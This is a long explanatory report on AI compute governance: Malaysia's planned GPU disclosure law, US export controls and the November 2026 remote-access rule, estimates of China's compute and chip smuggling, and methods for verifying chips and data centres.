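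On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a planned law would make data centres disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know where each site is and which operators and hyperscalers are involved. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 have started operating. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad.

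Power data would help catch only the crudest cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips seldom draw exactly their rated power, and that servers and cooling use electricity too. 10,000 Nvidia B200s are rated at 10 MW in total, but the whole site might draw 20 MW. If it draws only 2 MW, most of the chips are either somewhere else or not yet installed. If it draws 17 MW, 1,500 chips could be missing, or all 10,000 could be working slightly below full power. Inspectors would have to count the chips to find out, and Johari did not say whether the law would provide for inspections or require serial numbers.

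Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from hoarding power, but it would also make it more expensive to use a half-empty data centre as a front for smuggling.

Later in November Johari narrowed the plan to GPUs covered by US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that his ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China and that the government expects to introduce the data centre bill in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not know who uses the chips, because in colocation a data centre rents space and power to a company that brings its own servers. That company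 can then rent the servers to someone else, so a reporting law would have to cover the tenants as well as the owner of the building.

### Objections and replies

Cloud customers expect confidentiality, and foreign customers may not want an American company to report on them to the US government. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. But they argue that oversight of frontier AI needs mostly billing records and facts about companies, which privacy law protects less strictly than personal data. For a customer based in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead. The scheme would not cover ordinary users, which should reassure them. But under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would still collect the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners, and a developer's total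 compute use can reveal its plans.

Cost was a major complaint about the American proposal. For comparison, complying with rules against financial crime cost American banking institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. The Record reports that cloud companies also expected skilled attackers to fool them with false identities. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim but called the proposed measures ineffective.

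Egan and Heim's answer is to check only a few very large customers, most of whom use large providers with the resources to check them. With so few customers, government investigators could also make spot checks that would expose false documents. These points support their own scheme well but are a poor defence of the 2024 proposal, which would have covered even a foreign student with a free trial account. The proposal would, however, have let providers adapt their procedures to their size and apply for exemptions.

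Some commenters warned that foreign customers would leave American providers. A frontier developer could not easily leave now, because five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute and chips are scarce. A smaller customer that needs only a thousand chips has more choice. In the longer term, Egan and Heim want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to meet them. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that join, but warn that this might damage the American chip industry. Some governments might also keep their rules light to attract business, as Ireland attracted it with low corporate taxes.

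Companies that own their data centres are harder to oversee because they have no outside provider to check their figures. Epoch AI estimates that three of them, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, accounted for just over half of the compute that the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to these companies and adding inspections and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. That could work, but the government would have to do much of the checking that it hoped to leave to cloud companies. Even a separate provider may not be neutral, since Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and benefit when it grows.

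The US government may also lack the legal power to impose these duties. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply only to dealings with foreigners, and the president has to keep the emergency in force. Export law is an uncertain basis too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and that it had supported a bill to expand its authority. A company challenging the duties in court could cite that history. Congress could settle the matter with a new law, which Heim and colleagues expect a full scheme to require. Such a law could also cover American customers, whom the 2024 proposal left out even though most of the leading developers are American.

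## How export controls on chips and remote access work

American export law covers many of the AI chips outside the United States. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send these chips to certain countries or customers. BIS designed the controls for shipments of hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. Since November 2026, the controls have also covered much of that renting.

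### The parts of a control

An export control starts with a technical definition of the product. For AI chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. The definition also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could stay below the limit by dividing a powerful processor into several small ones.

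Until November 2026, the rules required a licence to ship the chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also required one for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid the control by ordering the chips through a German subsidiary.

Almost all AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would not apply to most of them. BIS therefore uses a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A controlled chip stays under these rules even after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

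Depending on the chip and the destination, BIS reviews an application with a presumption of denial, with a presumption of approval, or case by case. A presumption of denial makes a refusal very likely. Some duties also depend on what the supplier knows about the final user. Jones Day points out that knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so ignoring warning signs does not protect a supplier.

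Companies that break the rules can face large fines. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million to settle a case over $126 million of machines it sent through Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum. Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of shipments to Huawei.

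Fines alone may not deter a seller who is unlikely to get caught. If an illegal sale has a 75% profit margin and the fine is twice the sale price, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of paying it is above 37.5%. But people who break export law can also go to prison, and companies can lose the right to export.

### From the first controls to the H200

BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and published them six days later. BIS (2023) says they were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The limits applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in about a year, according to ChinaTalk's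 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026).

In October 2023 BIS rewrote the definition so that slow links no longer exempted a fast chip. The revision took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. That is only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models for users, which often depends more on memory than on the arithmetic speed BIS had limited.

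The Trump administration then allowed some sales to resume. In August 2025 it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). On 8 December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is much stronger than those chips and has the same arithmetic speed as the H100.

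A US rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at about the same time. To get a licence, the seller has to show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

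These changes did not immediately revive Nvidia's Chinese business. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. The Chinese government was also encouraging companies to buy domestic chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control advanced AI chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it released on 13 January 2025 and published two days later. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial.

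Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient (about 1,700 H100s) needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

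The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule would impose country quotas and worldwide licensing on mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of use. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule. The department argued that the requirements would hold back American innovation and offend dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

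On the same day, however, the department addressed remote access by warning that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms could be a sign of a prohibited military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. It set no numerical limit on such training until the following year.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

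BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. WilmerHale sees this unusual statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

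Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP scores. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

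A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also covers a non-Chinese customer acting as an intermediary, either by renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or by supplying such a company with models. Data centres that share work as a single pool count as one site, even if they are far apart.

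Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then has to resolve the problem before shipping.

A data centre that already has the chips must still get its own licence before it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, even if another firm imported the hardware. Suppliers must warn their customers about this requirement. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not settle what happens to a company that applies but has no licence by the deadline.

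BIS also said that an older control already covered data centres where a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of the computing capacity. It encouraged companies that had broken this control to report themselves. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Following that policy is no longer enough to comply with the rules. A site with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,900 to Chinese companies would meet Nvidia's requirement but exceed the new limit more than sixfold.

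One exemption covers compute used only for systems that recommend products or content, which may help some online shops and social media companies. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that the explanatory text seems to contradict the exemption by requiring these operators to get a licence after 90 days.

The next table shows how the rule would apply to five transactions.

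| Transaction | Licence under the new rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A French cloud company with no Chinese customers buys 10,000 B200s | No | The supplier only has to check the company's customers |
| The same company later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes | 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million |
| A Malaysian company buys 100 B200s to serve a local bank | Yes | Malaysia is one of five new licence countries |
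| Amazon installs 10,000 B200s in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers there | No | Amazon is American, but the supplier must report the shipment |
| A Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | Probably not | The data centre is in the United States |

The last case is a large gap, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects BIS to address.

The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from having foreign factories make AI chips they have designed. Some factories and packaging companies could previously clear such chips by certifying facts about them. The rule narrows these options and requires a licence for certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

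### What 12 million TPP can do

At 40% of their peak speed, H100s with a combined TPP of 12 million would need about a year to do 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 (the TPP of one H100) ≈ 758 H100s

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days

The same chips could train GPT-3 in 12 days but would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. About 300 Nvidia B200s have the same computing power. They would fill roughly four racks and need about 0.6 megawatts, an installation far too small to notice in a satellite image.

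A limit this low affects Chinese companies that want to serve customers abroad as well as those that want to train models. If 758 H100s averaged 10% of their peak speed while running a 400-billion-parameter model, they could produce about 16 million 500-token answers a day. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

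A developer could still get 28,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of 40 unconnected data centres, with no site above the limit. It could not easily use them for one large pre-training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for inference and for much of the text generation in reinforcement learning. It's also unclear how the limit applies to a data centre with several smaller Chinese customers. Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group, but a cautious operator might add up the compute used by all its Chinese customers.

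Exceeding the limit triggers a licence application, not an automatic ban. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year and will decide them case by case, but has not said which factors it will consider. The rule will mainly give the government information about Chinese customers if BIS approves most applications, but will remove a large source of compute if it refuses most of them.

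### Five new licence countries and the United Arab Emirates

Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to restricted users higher than normal there, and it may add more countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS could respond with measures such as import restrictions if governments tolerate evasion.

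Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the number and type of chips. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Amazon can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for every shipment. The exemption does not let American companies exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

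The United Arab Emirates gets better treatment because of its military and investment ties with the United States. In July 2026 BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The November rule keeps that arrangement. Most other shipments to the country need a licence but have a presumption of approval, so an Emirati buyer without prior approval is more likely to get chips than a similar buyer in Singapore, where BIS decides case by case. The limit on remote access by Chinese companies still applies in the United Arab Emirates.

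### Whether BIS had the power to issue the rule

BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would have settled the matter by redefining exports to include remote access. It would also have required cloud companies to verify their buyers and end users (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

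BIS attaches the new duties to chips already subject to its export controls. It treats a change in who uses the chips as a transfer, even if they stay in the same rack. This argument is stronger when a supplier is about to ship hardware to a data centre than when the owner of an existing data centre signs up a new customer. WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

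### Where China's compute comes from

Nobody outside China knows how much compute Chinese companies can use. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up estimates for four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
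| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The estimate for rented chips is the least certain. It starts with known projects, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, then adds an allowance for undiscovered arrangements. None of the four large American cloud companies that ChinaTalk asked would say how much compute Chinese customers used.

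Later estimates put the rented share lower. In November, ChinaTalk put it at about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented. The Syrian news agency SANA reports a similar share, 23%, and says South-East Asia supplies about three quarters of the rented compute. Four of the five new licence countries are in that region.

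The think tank expected China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the total is 4.6 million at the end of 2026 and grows steadily, it passes 6 million in late May 2027. If the new rule cut off all rented chips, China would reach 6 million only at the end of 2027, a delay of roughly seven months. ChinaTalk estimates about six months.

On these figures, seven months is close to the most the rule could achieve. BIS may grant licences, Chinese companies may rent chips in the United States or in small clusters, and some will probably smuggle more hardware instead.

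### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

ChinaTalk estimates that about 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025. For 2024, it uses the think tank CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips. Its first estimate for 2025 was 240,000, which it raised by 30% after news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which cases become public.

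Smugglers often send servers through several companies in different countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China this way. He attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

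Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a data centre operator in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after the operator blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Senators from both parties doubted his account. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted his testimony with his earlier assurances that Nvidia tracked every chip.

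Huang promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software for tracking chips. Congress is considering further controls in the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The hearing supported the view that chips are being smuggled and that sellers lose track of their chips after a few resales. It did not establish how many chips reached China or whether Megaspeed sent any.

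### What Huawei can supply

If the controls work as intended, Chinese developers have to rely on domestic chips, mainly from Huawei. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the largest sites that use these chips, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for dense AI hardware, and counted four buildings in the rest of the site, three of which were running.

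To estimate which chips were inside, they assumed that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time, and is about 5.5% now that Colossus 2 has expanded. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

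Horinger also needs much more electricity for the same work. It has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. China can build power stations quickly, so the shortage of good chips probably limits the site more than electricity does. But comparing two flagship sites exaggerates the difference between the countries if Chinese companies spread their chips among more buildings. Epoch AI's national estimates are better evidence of that difference. It estimates that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and the United States 72%.

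Memory is Huawei's main constraint. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, which expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia's chips should do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

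Some advocates of export controls claim more than this evidence supports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's. If the share is anywhere near 4%, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. The council's claim makes catching up seem harder than it is, though Huawei is far behind on either set of figures.

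### Chinese models and the missing compute

Chinese developers have kept fairly close to the leaders with much less compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that their best models are about 6.5 months behind, although American developers have about 16 times as much training compute. Many of these models are open-weight, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

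The think tank calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. That is plausible, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and if better algorithms make each operation three times as useful each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The think tank estimates that Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead by distilling American models, which would explain the whole difference between the expected lead and the actual one. The Chinese government rejects American accusations of malicious distillation.

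Many developers of good Chinese models may have used American chips, so the models do not prove that the controls have failed. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips. If DePue is right, they got around the controls, but their models are not evidence that Chinese developers can do without the hardware.

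Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, may be a counterexample. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those chips matched the 910C, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, 50 times the new limit on remote access. That is enough for a large training run, though a model's size does not show how good it is. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation.

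### Delay, lost sales and substitution

Delaying China's development of advanced AI by some months could be enough to justify the controls if the newest models have military uses, or if defenders need time to fix weaknesses that those models can find. Supporters of the controls expect China's compute shortage to get worse, because its demand for compute is growing faster than its chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also provide slightly more compute than ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the compute China had.

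Nvidia replies that the controls have reduced its sales without slowing China down. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export controls in general, but that Chinese customers would no longer accept weakened chips. Sales in China would give Nvidia money for research and keep Chinese programmers using its software. But in 2026 Nvidia could not make enough chips for its other customers, so selling to China would have left fewer for them. Lost sales will matter more if supply catches up with demand.

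Chinese companies are replacing foreign AI chips with domestic ones. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, and expects their shipments to grow by a little over 83%. If both forecasts are right, the total number of these chips sold in China will fall by about 8%. Chinese companies would then have most of a smaller market while demand for AI was rising quickly, which is what supporters of the controls would hope to see.

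The controls look less effective in the long term. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money and experience, and it now expects to launch its Ascend 960DT chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The Global Times is state-run, and an early launch does not show how many chips Huawei can make. The Chinese government would have promoted domestic chips even without American controls, so the controls are only partly responsible for Huawei's progress.

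Controls on remote access also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment lists three benefits of leaving cloud access open: American officials can learn what Chinese companies are doing, American suppliers keep their market share, and the United States can still cut off access later. These benefits are greatest when the cloud company is American. They are weaker when the company is a small Malaysian operator that does not know who its tenants' customers are, unless a licence rule requires it to find out.

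Third countries bear much of the burden. Local companies in the five new licence countries have to wait for American approval to buy chips for ordinary customers, and operators in Europe have to collect ownership details from their customers or risk losing their chip supply. Countries that resent this have a reason to buy from Huawei, but for now Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, so it is unlikely to replace Nvidia in many of these countries.

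### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Researchers can test the rule's effect after the deadline of 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses most licences and compute matters as much as supporters believe, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year, and companies in China should pay more than companies elsewhere to rent an Nvidia chip. If the gap stays near 6.5 months and rental prices hardly change, either companies are getting around the rule or Chinese developers can manage with less compute. Researchers would have to allow for distillation, which could hide the effect of a hardware shortage. The gap could also widen because American developers got better at blocking distillation, even if the export rule had no effect.

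If both governments allowed sales of the H200, Chinese companies' purchases would show how good the domestic alternatives are. If the companies still bought Huawei's chips for training, Nvidia would be right that the controls had created a serious competitor. If they rushed to buy H200s, the controls would still be denying China something it could not make for itself. Another test is how Huawei's output compares with Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, which depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory.

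BIS could make these comparisons much easier by publishing how many licences it grants and how much TPP they cover. The monthly reports and customer checks under the new rule should give it better data on rented chips than anyone has had before. Smuggling will remain harder to measure. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of smuggled compute is seven times its lowest, so enforcement could halve the flow without outsiders being able to tell.

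## How chips and data centres could be checked

Better checks on the chips would reduce this uncertainty. An inspector enforcing an export rule, a compute threshold or a treaty would need to know where the chips are, how many there are and what kind of work they do. The kind of work is much harder to find out than the location or number.

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how close each is to practical use. The table gives the ratings of the most important ones.

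| Method | What it could show or do | Ansari's rating | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have which chips | Near-term | Proposed |
| Timed location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has | Deployable now | In use for some exports |
| Power monitoring | Whether chips are busy | Deployable now for rough detection | In use for billing |
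| Training logs that inspectors can replay | Which model a developer trained | Needs research and development | Proposed |
| Operation counters and licences on the chip | How much work a chip does, with a limit | Needs research and development | Proposed |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Prevents unapproved runs | Speculative | Proposed |

"Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no new science. The ratings are Ansari's judgements based on public documents, and chip makers may have made more progress in private.

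### Registries and location checks

A registry would give every AI chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory until it is destroyed. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so governments could have new chips numbered there. Owners would have to declare the millions of chips already sold. But a registry contains only what people report, so inspectors would also need a way to check that a chip is at its recorded location.

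One way is to time a message. A landmark server, whose position the inspector knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number proves that the reply is new. The travel time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away:

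300 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. If the server is in Singapore, this reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but doesn't distinguish Johor from Bangkok. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight route, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner with a bad connection could fail the check. A chip cannot seem closer than it is, because its reply cannot travel faster than light. The check locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key.

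Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen landmark servers for the software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Versions that resist physical tampering need more research.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to Wccftech, its location software was optional for customers at first, identified the country a chip was in and had no kill switch. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool estimates location from communication delays and data about the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging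 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the first group of chips at Colossus 2. The owner installs a program on each server, and Nvidia says the program can read the machine's state but not change it. Each chip signs a description of its firmware, the software built into the hardware, and Nvidia checks daily that nobody has altered the firmware. These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200.

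A smuggler can choose not to run the program. The chip then disappears from the owner's inventory, but that helps only if someone asks where it went. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, but has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

### The Chip Security Act

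Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would also make chip makers report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

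The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but would leave the department considerable discretion. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives it up to a year and accepts periodic audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for regular audits and wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

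The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool abroad is better evidence than either statement. It suggests that software checks are practical when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that the checks can withstand a determined smuggler.

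### Counting chips and measuring power

Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count chips, and they don't need to check every one. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and 500 are missing. An inspector who looks for 59 of the listed chips, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). If only 100 are missing, the inspector has to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

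The highest level of auditing that researchers have proposed would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and laboratory tests that destroy a sample of chips. Ansari notes that the researchers themselves do not consider this feasible yet.

Meters could monitor chips between inspectors' visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes devices that staff could add to existing hardware to record the chips' power use and the traffic between them. The devices would send their readings to inspectors and reveal any tampering. They could show that 10,000 chips had been heavily used for a month and had exchanged data constantly, but not which calculation they had done.

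Meters would be most conclusive for chips that are supposed to be off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. It would be reliable but very expensive, because a site like Colossus 2, which cost roughly $47 billion, would earn nothing while shut down.

### Proving what work the chips did

To learn which model a developer trained, inspectors would need a record that the developer can't easily fake. Ansari describes one that the researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed. Firmware on the chips would save a snapshot of the model's weights at intervals during training. It would also compute a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and could send the hash to a server that the inspectors trust.

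The developer would later give the inspectors a transcript of the run, including the training data and settings. The inspectors would choose a few pairs of consecutive snapshots, repeat the training between each pair and compare the results. They would not need logs from every chip, because a large training run uses so many chips that a small random sample would probably include some of them.

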